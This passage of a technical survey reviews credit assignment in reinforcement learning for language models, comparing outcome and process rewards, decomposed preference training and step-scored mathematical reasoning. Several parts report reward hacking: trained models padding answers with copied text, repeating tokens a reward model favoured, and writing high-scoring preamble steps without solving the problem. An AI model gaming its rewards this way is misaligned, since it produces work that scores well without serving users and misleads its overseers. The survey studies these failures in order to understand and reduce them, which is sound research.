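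The result extends to comparisons, but if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and total rewards range from 0 to $V$, the bound is multiplied by $V e^{2V}$. The exponential part of this factor is 7.4 at $V = 1$ and about 22,000 at $V = 5$. Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for DPO.

For text, however, the state contains everything written so far, so only one route leads to each state. The coverage ratio then becomes the ratio for complete answers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. In the original maze, where the state is the list of choices, the ratio rises from 4 to 1,048,576. If a base model produced the data and gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the ratio for a policy that always gives that answer is $1/\alpha$. This is harmless at $\alpha = 0.3$, but when $\alpha$ is one in a million, the theorem guarantees little.

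Jia and colleagues also justify one way of turning outcomes into step rewards. A developer picks any fixed policy, estimates its advantage at each step by finishing the attempt many times from there, and uses the advantage as the reward. This doesn't change which policy is best. In a deterministic task without discounting, the advantage is $r + V(s') - V(s)$, the task's own reward plus a difference of potentials, so this is a case of the shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell had found to preserve the best policy. Using the action value instead can lead to a worse policy.

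### When the agent has to explore

Recorded data may already contain good attempts, but an agent that collects its own data has to find them. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the coverage ratio with a property of the task itself, called coverability. It is the coverage ratio of the best dataset $D$ that anyone could choose in advance:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{D}\, \max_{\pi,t,s,a} \frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)}{D_t(s,a)}.$$

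They give an algorithm that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, T^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ measures the size of the classes of value and reward functions it considers. Those classes have to contain good approximations to the true functions. The algorithm looks for the combination of reward and value functions that promises the highest return while still fitting the observed totals, and then tries the corresponding policy. It has to choose both functions together. An agent that first fits a reward function and then explores with it can get stuck where it gathers no useful data, and may never learn the task.

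The method is simpler when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text, because the reward for a step equals $Q(s,a) - V(s')$. The agent can therefore predict the total reward with a value function and no separate reward function. Chen and colleagues also prove that their main algorithm works with Bradley-Terry comparisons instead of scores, with the same dependence on coverability, horizon and accuracy.

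These guarantees are useful only if $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small. It is 4 for the maze whose state is the junction number, but 1,048,576 for the original maze, because for each possible last move some policy is certain to make it, and no dataset can give extra weight to all of these moves. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is also large for text, unless the policies under consideration are restricted to a small part of the possible answers.

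Chen and colleagues then show that learning from step rewards can take exponentially fewer episodes than learning from only their total. They construct tasks with two decisions, known transitions, and rewards that depend on $d$ unknown numbers through a nearly linear formula. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy when the learner sees a reward after each decision. When it sees only the total, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$. Learning from the total is as hard as learning from a reward that is flat except near one unknown direction in a $d$-dimensional space.

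This doesn't contradict their positive result, which relies on good coverability that these tasks lack. The fast method with step rewards exploits the simple formula for each reward, but the sum of the rewards has no simple formula. The gap also can't be due to a long horizon, since there are only two decisions.

### How much depends on the base model

Neither set of results explicitly includes a base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) builds its analysis around one, using a simplified language model. The model generates answers of $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices for each token, and training changes only its last layer. The analysis assumes that every prompt has exactly one correct answer, and that some setting of the last layer scores each correct token above the alternatives by a margin of at least $m$ when the earlier tokens are correct.

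For each training prompt, the current model writes one answer. If it is wrong, the algorithm draws more answers, half of them from the base model and half at random, until one is correct or it reaches a limit. It then updates the model on the correct answer. On prompts where the base model succeeds with probability at least $\alpha$, the number of rewards it has to request to get the error down to $\varepsilon$ is, ignoring logarithms, of the order of

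$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The term $1/\alpha$ is the average number of answers a base model has to write to get a correct one. When $\alpha = 0.01$, that average is 100.

The error over all prompts depends on those the base model handles worst. Suppose it succeeds at least 1 per cent of the time on 95 per cent of prompts and does no better than chance on the rest. An overall error of 10 per cent is then affordable. To get below 5 per cent, however, the algorithm has to learn from prompts on which it finds a correct answer only by luck. The worst-case costs with outcome and process rewards are

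$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big(k^N + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{m^2}\Big(Nk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The second bound assumes a check after every token, so the algorithm can draw tokens for one position until the check accepts one, then move on to the next. In the ten-junction maze, where $k = 4$ and $N = 10$, the leading term is $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ for the first bound and $10 \times 4 = 40$ for the second.

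Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no other algorithm can do much better with outcome rewards in the worst case. Better pretraining isn't a general solution either. On some tasks, any pretraining method with too few examples leaves the model no better than chance on the hardest prompts. With enough examples to avoid this, ordinary supervised training already gets the error about as low as required.

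In a synthetic test with answers of 128 tokens, the base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion on 4 of 32 groups of prompts. After 4,000 steps with outcome rewards, the model had made no progress on these four groups, while process rewards raised its average success on them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers per problem. The fine-tuned model did better overall, but both versions failed all 64 attempts on some problems. This fits the theory, but a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem would also fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The two versions also differ in more than training on outcomes.

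The theorems are more compatible than they first appear. Jia and colleagues assume data that already contains good behaviour, which for text means a base model with a reasonable $\alpha$. The exponential scaling in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis arises when $\alpha$ is tiny. The maze shows how quickly the advantage of step-by-step checks shrinks as the starting policy improves. The last two columns give the average number of checks needed to find the correct route once.

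| Chance of a correct choice at each junction | Chance of a correct route | Checks at the end only | Checks after every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 63% | 1% | 102 | 16 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 | 11 |

Each check at the end also requires ten choices, compared with one for a check along the way. Checking along the way reduces the number of choices needed by a factor of about 260,000 in the first row, but by less than 3 in the last. Intermediate rewards therefore matter most on problems that the base model almost never solves. They can improve much less in ordinary preference training, where every answer gets a graded score and many are already decent.

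The figure of 40 also depends on a very strong assumption, that the check reports without error whether the tokens so far match the one correct answer. Anyone with such a check could find the answer to a training problem by trying the possible tokens one position at a time, then use ordinary supervised training. Real problems have many acceptable answers, and a writer can recover from a bad sentence. A trained process reward model will also make mistakes. If it judged each token correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would judge every token of a 1,000-token answer correctly about once in 23,000 answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently.

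Much of the saving doesn't require a check at every step. In the maze with random choices, the learner needs about $5 \times 4^2 = 80$ tries at a pair of corridors if it is checked after every second junction, and about 2,048 tries at a run of five if it is checked only halfway and at the end. A developer may therefore gain more from verifying a few intermediate results reliably than from scoring every token badly.

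## Decomposition in preference-based fine-tuning

Methods such as Step-DPO compare mathematical solutions step by step, since a reader can check each step. An ordinary answer or summary has no obvious intermediate steps, and people usually judge it as a whole. Researchers who want to decompose preference training therefore have to define the parts themselves. Some have split the task or the reward. Others have kept the single final score and either grouped several tokens into one action or distributed the score across the text.

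### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) split the task itself in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 models to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarises the result. This repeats until a single summary covers the whole book.

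One model does all of these tasks. It first learned to imitate summaries written by people, and was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a drift penalty, using a reward model learned from comparisons. Each task is a separate episode whose reward depends only on how well the summary covers the text the model received, so no reward passes from the book summary back to the passage summaries. Of the three parts of decomposition, the method uses only rewards before the end, since it has a single policy that still chooses one token at a time.

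The main aim of decomposing book summarization was to save the judges' time. A judge has to read a whole book to compare two summaries of it, and Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times as much per comparison as it does with decomposition. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but human judges still take just as long to read one.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 per cent, but its average was well below that of human writers. Comparing summaries was an efficient way to give feedback. On single passages, a smaller model that learned from 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one that imitated 20,000 summaries, and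 people made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

Training on the higher levels of the tree helped much less. Models trained only on a book's opening passages and the first summary above them did about as well as models trained on every level. Two of the likely reasons also apply to robots controlled by manager and worker policies. First, the inputs to a higher-level task come from a model that keeps changing, so they differ from the inputs used in training. Second, errors accumulate from lower levels to higher ones, and the whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level.

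The local rewards have the same weakness as MAXQ's subtasks, which can each be solved optimally without the overall solution being optimal. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. In a detective story, a detail may become important only 200 pages later, so a judge comparing summaries of the early passage has no reason to reward the one that includes it.

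Wu, Ouyang and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained only on judgments of whole-book summaries. Their results show that decomposition can make human feedback affordable, but not how much it helps the model learn from a given amount of feedback.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, kept the task whole and split the reward. They use several reward models, one for each type of error, and each of them scores segments of the answer, such as sentences. If segment $j$ for error type $k$ ends at token $T_j^k$, the reward at token $t$, leaving aside the usual drift penalty, is

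$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ is the weight of the error type. The method adds intermediate rewards to ordinary PPO with a flat policy.

"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" begins with a clean test of whether preference training benefits from rewards given before the text is finished. GPT-2 continued prompts that often lead it to write toxic text, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. Let $P_j$ be the score after $j$ sentences. One version of the training gave a single reward of $1 - P_J$ after the last sentence, $J$. The other gave a reward of $P_{j-1} - P_j$ after each sentence $j$.

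Suppose the toxicity is 0 before the first sentence and then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after the three sentences of an answer. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5, while the single reward for the whole answer is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without discounting, the two totals rank all answers in the same way because they always differ by 1. Each sentence reward is a difference of potentials, and the model receives the penalty for the second sentence as soon as it has written it.

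| | Toxicity (worst of four samples) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, so a low value is a rough sign of fluency. The sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in far fewer training steps. This is good evidence that the timing of a reward can matter even when its total stays the same and the texts are at most 48 tokens long. However, Perspective supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, and the sentence rewards required more queries to it.

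In their second experiment, Wu, Hu and colleagues changed much more than the timing. A small model, T5-large, answered questions using passages from Wikipedia, and judges marked the errors in its answers. The researchers trained three reward models on these marks. One scores each part of a sentence +1 or −1 for relevance, another scores each sentence +1 or −1 for factual accuracy, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on the same judges' choices between whole answers.

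Human raters found the answers from the model trained with detailed rewards more complete in 19.5 per cent of 200 cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. They rated the overall quality of these answers better in 30.5 per cent of cases (61 answers) and worse in 24.5 per cent (49 answers). The difference in overall quality could easily be due to chance.

The improvement in completeness may come from better rewards rather than earlier ones. Marked errors carry more information than a preference alone. The ordinary reward model matched human choices between answers only 57.2 per cent of the time, while the completeness model reached 70.9 per cent on its narrower question.

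These rewards also change the task, because a longer answer can receive more of them. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, much of it copied from the passages. A copied sentence is unlikely to contain a factual error, so each probably received another reward, much as the simulated bicycle received more for every lap.

### A threshold as a subgoal

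Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, cite hierarchical reinforcement learning directly as a remedy for sparse rewards. They divide training into two subtasks. The model first has to write an answer with a high overall score, and then improve it in one particular respect. With $R_h$ for the overall score and $f_j$ for the factuality score of sentence $j$, the total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_h & \text{if } R_h < c, \\ w R_h + \sum_j \sigma(f_j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

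The threshold $c$ is set so that about 30 per cent of the starting model's answers exceed it. The function $\sigma$ makes every factuality score positive, so crossing the threshold increases an answer's reward.

ALARM's threshold applies only to a finished answer, unlike the halfway position in the maze. The next attempt starts from scratch, so the threshold can't shorten the search within an answer. The method doesn't use decisions that span several steps or separate policies. It assigns the factuality rewards to individual sentences, but only if the whole answer has scored well enough.

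Lai and colleagues trained T5-large on the question-answering data from the fine-grained study. They also trained a similar model, mT5-base, to translate from Spanish to English, with a grammar reward instead of a factuality reward. GPT-3.5 compared the results. The table gives ALARM's win rate in per cent, with the variation over three training runs.

| ALARM compared with | Question answering | Translation |
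|---|---|---|
| Overall score alone | 59.1 ± 1.9 | 51.0 ± 1.7 |
| Factuality or grammar alone | 49.2 ± 4.0 | 52.2 ± 2.1 |
| Both rewards, no threshold | 54.0 ± 5.9 | 52.0 ± 3.1 |

ALARM clearly beat the overall score on question answering, but it did no better than the factuality reward alone. The last row tests the hierarchy by comparing ALARM with a plain sum of the same two rewards, and ALARM's lead there is smaller than the variation between runs. The factuality reward therefore explains the gain at least as well as the two subtasks do. GPT-3.5 is also an old and fairly weak judge. Lai and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and discarded every pair where the verdict changed, so the win rates cover only part of the test set.

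### Longer actions

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, left the reward alone and made the actions longer. They group the tokens of a finished answer into macro actions, usually of five tokens each, and apply PPO to these groups. A macro action $\omega_\tau$ has one advantage, $A_\tau$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training maximises the average of

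$$\min\big(\rho_\tau A_\tau,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_\tau, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_\tau\big), \qquad \rho_\tau = \prod_{t \in \omega_\tau} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer. If each of five tokens has become 1.05 times as probable, $\rho_\tau$ is 1.28, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2 even though no single token does. The published code differs from this formula. It applies the limit to each token separately, so the macro action affects only the value estimates and the advantage that its tokens share.

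This uses temporal abstraction but not the other two parts of decomposition. The model still generates one token at a time, there is no second policy, and the reward model still gives one score at the end.

Macro actions might help, probably because they make the advantages of early tokens depend much less on the value network's forecasts. PPO bases its advantages partly on these forecasts and partly on the final score, in a mix controlled by $\lambda$, here 0.95. In an episode with $T$ actions, the final score enters the first action's advantage with a weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$. For a summary of 35 tokens, this weight is 17 per cent when each token is an action and 74 per cent when the tokens are grouped into seven macro actions of five. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that PPO's reward fell as it relied more on its value network. A comparison with ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 0.99$, which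 would give a weight of about 71 per cent, would show how much the macro actions themselves contribute.

Chai and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful and harmless dialogue, and long answers to questions. The table gives the reward model's average scores.

| Model | Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | PPO | 0.84 | 1.31 | −0.62 |
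| | Macro actions | 1.41 | 1.55 | −0.60 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | PPO | 1.90 | 1.05 | −0.61 |
| | Macro actions | 2.47 | 1.24 | −0.56 |

Training with macro actions reached PPO's score 1.7 to 2 times faster. The paper also reports the score differences as percentages, such as a 68 per cent gain for the smaller model on summaries, but these mean little because the scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.57 means a judge would choose the higher-scoring summary about 64 per cent of the time. The gaps for dialogue correspond to 55 or 56 per cent.

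Human raters compared 50 pairs of answers in each test. For summaries, they preferred the answers from macro-action training in 74 per cent of cases with the smaller model and 69 per cent with the larger one. Chance is unlikely to explain these results. For dialogue, the figures were 52 and 56 per cent, which are too close to 50 per cent to show a difference. Three people rated the larger model's answers in these two tests, but only one person rated the smaller model's.

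The strongest evidence that macro actions help comes from programming, where tests of the code replace the reward model. With macro actions, the larger model solved 9.5 per cent of problems at the first attempt, up from 7.0 per cent, and the smaller model solved 5.5 per cent, up from 4.9 per cent. This fits the explanation based on $\lambda$. In a program of 200 tokens, the final score has a weight of 0.004 per cent in the first token's advantage. If the program is divided into 10-token macro actions, as in this test, the weight in the first macro action's advantage is 38 per cent.

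But these results don't support an explanation in terms of subgoals. When Chai and colleagues varied the length of the macro actions on the summary task, they got the highest reward by treating the whole summary as one action, which leaves no intermediate point. Where a macro action ended also mattered little. Cutting the summary at phrase boundaries scored 1.37, and cutting it after every fifth token scored 1.40. Phrase boundaries did somewhat better in dialogue, scoring 1.64 against 1.55.

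The whole-summary version earned a higher reward than the version with five-token actions, but GPT-4 rated its summaries lower. In one published example, the whole-summary version wrote a single rambling sentence about an overweight cat and wrongly gave the owner's other cat the same age and weight. For dialogue, 10-token actions earned the highest reward.

Action length can't be the full explanation either. RLOO, which also treats the answer as one action, scored only 0.81 on summaries in the same study, about the same as PPO. This is hard to reconcile with the success of the whole-summary version, though differences in baselines or tuning may explain the discrepancy.

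Two later methods lengthen the unit of training without adding subgoals. *ARCA* groups macro actions with GSPO, a 2025 method that applies PPO's probability ratio, and the limit on that ratio, to the whole answer. *SoccerNarrate* (2026), which trains a model to comment on football matches, applies DPO to fixed-length windows of commentary, because single remarks are often too brief to compare, while a window can cover a complete event on the pitch.

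### Dividing up the final score

A reward model does more computation than its single output reveals, and some of it may indicate which tokens mattered. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to a layer's output. They take the weights from the last layer of the reward model and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight of token $t$ and $\kappa$ for a number between 0 and 1, the reward for each token is

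$$r_t = \kappa\, \alpha_t R_\phi(x,y) \;+\; \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\, R_\phi(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{before it.} \end{cases}$$

This changes only the timing of the rewards. They always add up to the original score, so the ranking of complete answers doesn't change. The method needs no new labels and almost no extra computation. *RED* (2024) also redistributes the reward model's single score over the tokens.

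Chan and colleagues also prove that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, by writing them as a difference of potentials. But a potential can depend only on the text so far, whereas the final score and the attention weights depend on tokens the model hasn't written yet. A token can therefore affect the rewards for earlier tokens, but PPO assumes it can't and credits each token only with the rewards from that point on.

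Suppose the second token of a two-token answer can be good or bad. With the good token, the answer scores 1 and the token's attention weight is 0.1. With the bad token, the score is 0.5 and the weight is 0.9. At $\kappa = 1$, the good token's reward is 0.1 and the bad token's is 0.45, so PPO would learn to produce the bad one. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the rewards are 0.55 and 0.475, which favors the good token. Such cases may be rare, since Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three tests, and good results even at $\kappa = 1$.

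The newest study of this kind, *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), first divides the reward model's score among sentences. It replaces each sentence of an answer with several alternatives and measures how the score changes. It then uses these changes to calculate each sentence's share, with a formula from bargaining theory that prevents any sentence from getting almost nothing. Finally, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

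These shares are always positive, as attention weights are, so they can indicate how much a sentence mattered but not whether it helped or hurt. A false sentence in a high-scoring answer, for example, still gets a positive share. The toxicity rewards are more informative in this respect, because a harmful sentence gets a negative reward even in an otherwise harmless answer.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on dialogue and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the answers. The new method won 53 per cent of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 36.5 per cent. Against attention-based rewards, it won 51.5 per cent and lost 38 per cent. It also came out ahead when a separate reward model scored the answers, but its lead over attention-based rewards was smaller, at 48.7 to 43.8 per cent.

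They argue that rewards for single tokens amplify the noise in the reward model, and that sentences are a safer unit. In their tests with aggressive training settings, token rewards were less stable early on. By the end of normal training, however, the model trained with only token rewards scored higher than the one trained with only sentence rewards. Models with higher final scores had also drifted further from the starting model, so some of the differences may reflect larger updates instead of better credit assignment.

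### Learning a reward for each part

Instead of dividing up a finished score, a developer can train a model to reward the parts directly. This still requires no labels beyond comparisons of whole answers. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train a model with DPO and then use it as a source of token rewards for PPO:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

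A token that DPO has made twice as probable gets a reward of $0.69\beta$, and one it has made half as probable gets $-0.69\beta$. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so these rewards add up to the score DPO gives the whole answer. Each reward depends only on the text up to that token, which avoids the problem with attention weights.

This method beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. It also matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO levelled off. But it differs from standard PPO in both the source and the timing of its rewards, so it is unclear which difference produced the lead.

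Tokens are often fragments of words, and a fragment is hard to judge before the rest of the word appears. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards short segments of up to about twenty tokens. A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities exceeds 1.75, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

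Yin and colleagues' reward model scores each segment, and the average over the answer replaces the single score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model learns from the usual comparisons. During PPO, the tokens of a segment share its score equally. They describe each segment as one action, but they add the segment rewards to a standard PPO program, so the main change is in the rewards.

They compared different units on three models, one of which, Phi-3-mini, had already been trained on preference comparisons with DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length.

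| Unit that receives a reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Whole answer | 27.1 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | – | – |
| Token | 27.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Segment scores averaged and given at the end | 27.2 | – | – |

Segments ranked first each time, but with only 805 test prompts, their small lead over tokens on Llama-3-8B could be due to chance. Sentences did no better than whole answers by this measure, which is evidence against treating sentences as the natural unit.

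The last row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same segment reward model but gives the reward only at the end. The advantage over an ordinary reward model then disappears, so early rewards seem to account for the gain of about 4 points. However, the two setups also combine segment scores differently. The delayed reward is the average of the scores, while the early rewards add up to their sum. If a typical segment scores 0.5, another typical segment leaves the average unchanged but raises the sum by 0.5, which favors longer responses.

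Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average score for segments at the same relative position in an answer and dividing by the usual spread. A typical segment then earns about zero, which removes the incentive to collect more rewards. Frequent rewards helped only with this correction. Without it, the answers got longer and the win rate on Phi-3-mini fell to 19.6 per cent, well below the result with rewards for whole answers.

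A developer also cannot simply apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. When Yin and colleagues scored segments with a reward model trained only on complete answers, the win rate dropped to 14.4 per cent, below that of the starting model, and the resulting answers shrank to a third of their usual length.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of these studies score outputs with language models, often including the reward model that supplied the training signal. A policy can raise its score without writing better text. In the question-answering test by Chai and colleagues, the models eventually learned to repeat tokens because the reward model scored repetition highly, and the researchers had to stop training early.

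Human ratings are more trustworthy but still noisy. In the same study, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 58 per cent of the summary pairs for the smaller model and 64 per cent for the larger one. Human raters agreed with each other on 64 per cent of summaries, so GPT-4 was not obviously worse than a second human rater. With agreement this low, 50 comparisons can reveal only large differences.

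The models are also small by current standards. All have fewer than 10 billion parameters except the book summariser and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, on which macro actions also beat PPO. Early rewards may improve a stronger model less.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of subgoals. The toxicity test and the delayed segment rewards come closest to isolating the timing of a reward, but a sentence or segment is only a completed stretch of text, not a goal the model chose in advance. A test of subgoals would need a recognisable partial result, such as a correct outline for a report, and two training runs with the same total reward. Only one run would give part of that reward when the model reaches the partial result. A test of a full hierarchy would also need a higher policy that decides what to aim for next, like the higher-level robot policies that learned from comparisons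 in PIPER and DIPPER.

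## Rewarding the steps of a reasoning text

Developers have scored the steps of mathematical solutions, both to choose among finished solutions and to train the model that writes them. Choosing solutions this way has worked well, but training on the scores has often taught models to write steps that score highly even when they are wrong.

### Is a reasoning step a subgoal?

Every route out of the ten-junction maze passes through the same halfway position, but an algebra problem rarely has a step that every solution shares. One solver may rearrange an equation while another tries a few values and finds the answer, and both can be right. Even two solutions that reach the same equation are in different states if the wording before it differs.

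A step label also differs from a reward for reaching a subgoal because it records whether a line is correct given the lines before it. A correct line, such as a restatement of the problem, may bring the solver no closer to the answer. Therefore, only some of the steps that can be checked are necessary for reaching the answer.

### Choosing among solutions

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used school mathematics to compare outcome reward models, which learn only from the final answer, with process reward models, which learn from a label for every step. According to Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the two led to similar final performance, but step labels reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

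Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and many more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the training used labels only up to the first mistake. The process reward model learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a whole solution was the product of these probabilities.

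To test the reward model, the researchers had a fixed language model write many solutions to each of 500 problems and had the reward model pick one for each. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it reached 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which both learned from the same ones, with the large process model providing the labels instead of humans. The model trained on step labels did better at every amount of data tested.

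This is good evidence that step labels produce a better reward model, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. When a reward model is used only to choose among texts, one that it scores too highly turns up by chance, but during reinforcement learning every update moves the language model towards writing such texts.

A reinforcement learner normally maximises the sum of its rewards, so an extra step can raise the total even when it lowers the product of the step probabilities. If each step has a probability of 0.9, adding a fifth step to four lowers the product from 0.66 to 0.59 but raises the sum from 3.6 to 4.5.

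### Step scores without human labels

Human step labels are expensive, so later methods use success rates instead. A model finishes a partial solution $s$ several times, as in VinePPO, and the share of correct answers estimates the success rate, $\hat V(s)$. The progress made by step $k$ is the change in this estimate, $\hat V(s_{k+1}) - \hat V(s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the text before step $k$.

In one problem from the labelling interface that Lightman and colleagues used, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The solver has to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose a model gets the right answer in four of eight attempts when given only the problem, a success rate of 0.5. It then writes the solution below, which is shown here with invented success rates from eight continuations after each unfinished step.

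| Step | Success rate after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.500 | 0 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.750 | +0.250 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.125 | −0.750 |
| x = 7 | 0 | −0.125 |

The fourth line contains the mistake, and measuring progress identifies it, whereas GRPO would give all five lines the same negative advantage. The estimates are noisy. With eight continuations, the rise of 0.25 at the second step is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance, but the drop of 0.75 is much too large to attribute to chance.

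If a developer used the success rates themselves as rewards, the wrong solution could earn more than a correct one by repeating a line. As written, it would earn 2.25 in total, while a solution that expanded the bracket correctly and finished, with a success rate of 1 after each of the last two steps, would earn 4.125. But if copying the third line leaves the success rate unchanged, the wrong solution could copy it three more times before making the mistake and earn 4.875.

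Progress rewards remove this incentive because copied lines make no progress and so earn nothing. Over a whole solution, the rewards add up to the final reward minus the starting success rate, here 0 − 0.5, and like other differences of potentials they leave the ranking of solutions unchanged. The algorithm also has to use each step's own progress as that step's advantage. If it credited the third line with all the progress from there on, the line would get −0.75, and the advantages would again fail to show where the mistake occurred.

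A success rate also depends on which model continues the solution, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. This may help explain a finding reviewed in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) that labels made from continuations are often worse than human labels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, adds that scores from process reward models are only proxies for a step's effect until someone checks them against actual continuations.

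### How models exploit step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out the developers' reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also expected the policy to exploit any learned step scorer, which would then need regular retraining. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, they instead used simple rules that checked the final answer and its format.

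In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blamed much of the exploitation on adding up the scores. They trained a process reward model on the labels from Lightman and colleagues and used it to fine-tune models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the first three steps describe what the model will do, and the other six attempt the solution, but several of those six are wrong.

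| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Sum from this step on | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Minimum rule | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With sums, training makes the first three steps more likely and all the others less likely. The model learns to talk about the problem without solving it. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, which others already used when choosing among solutions. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

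$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

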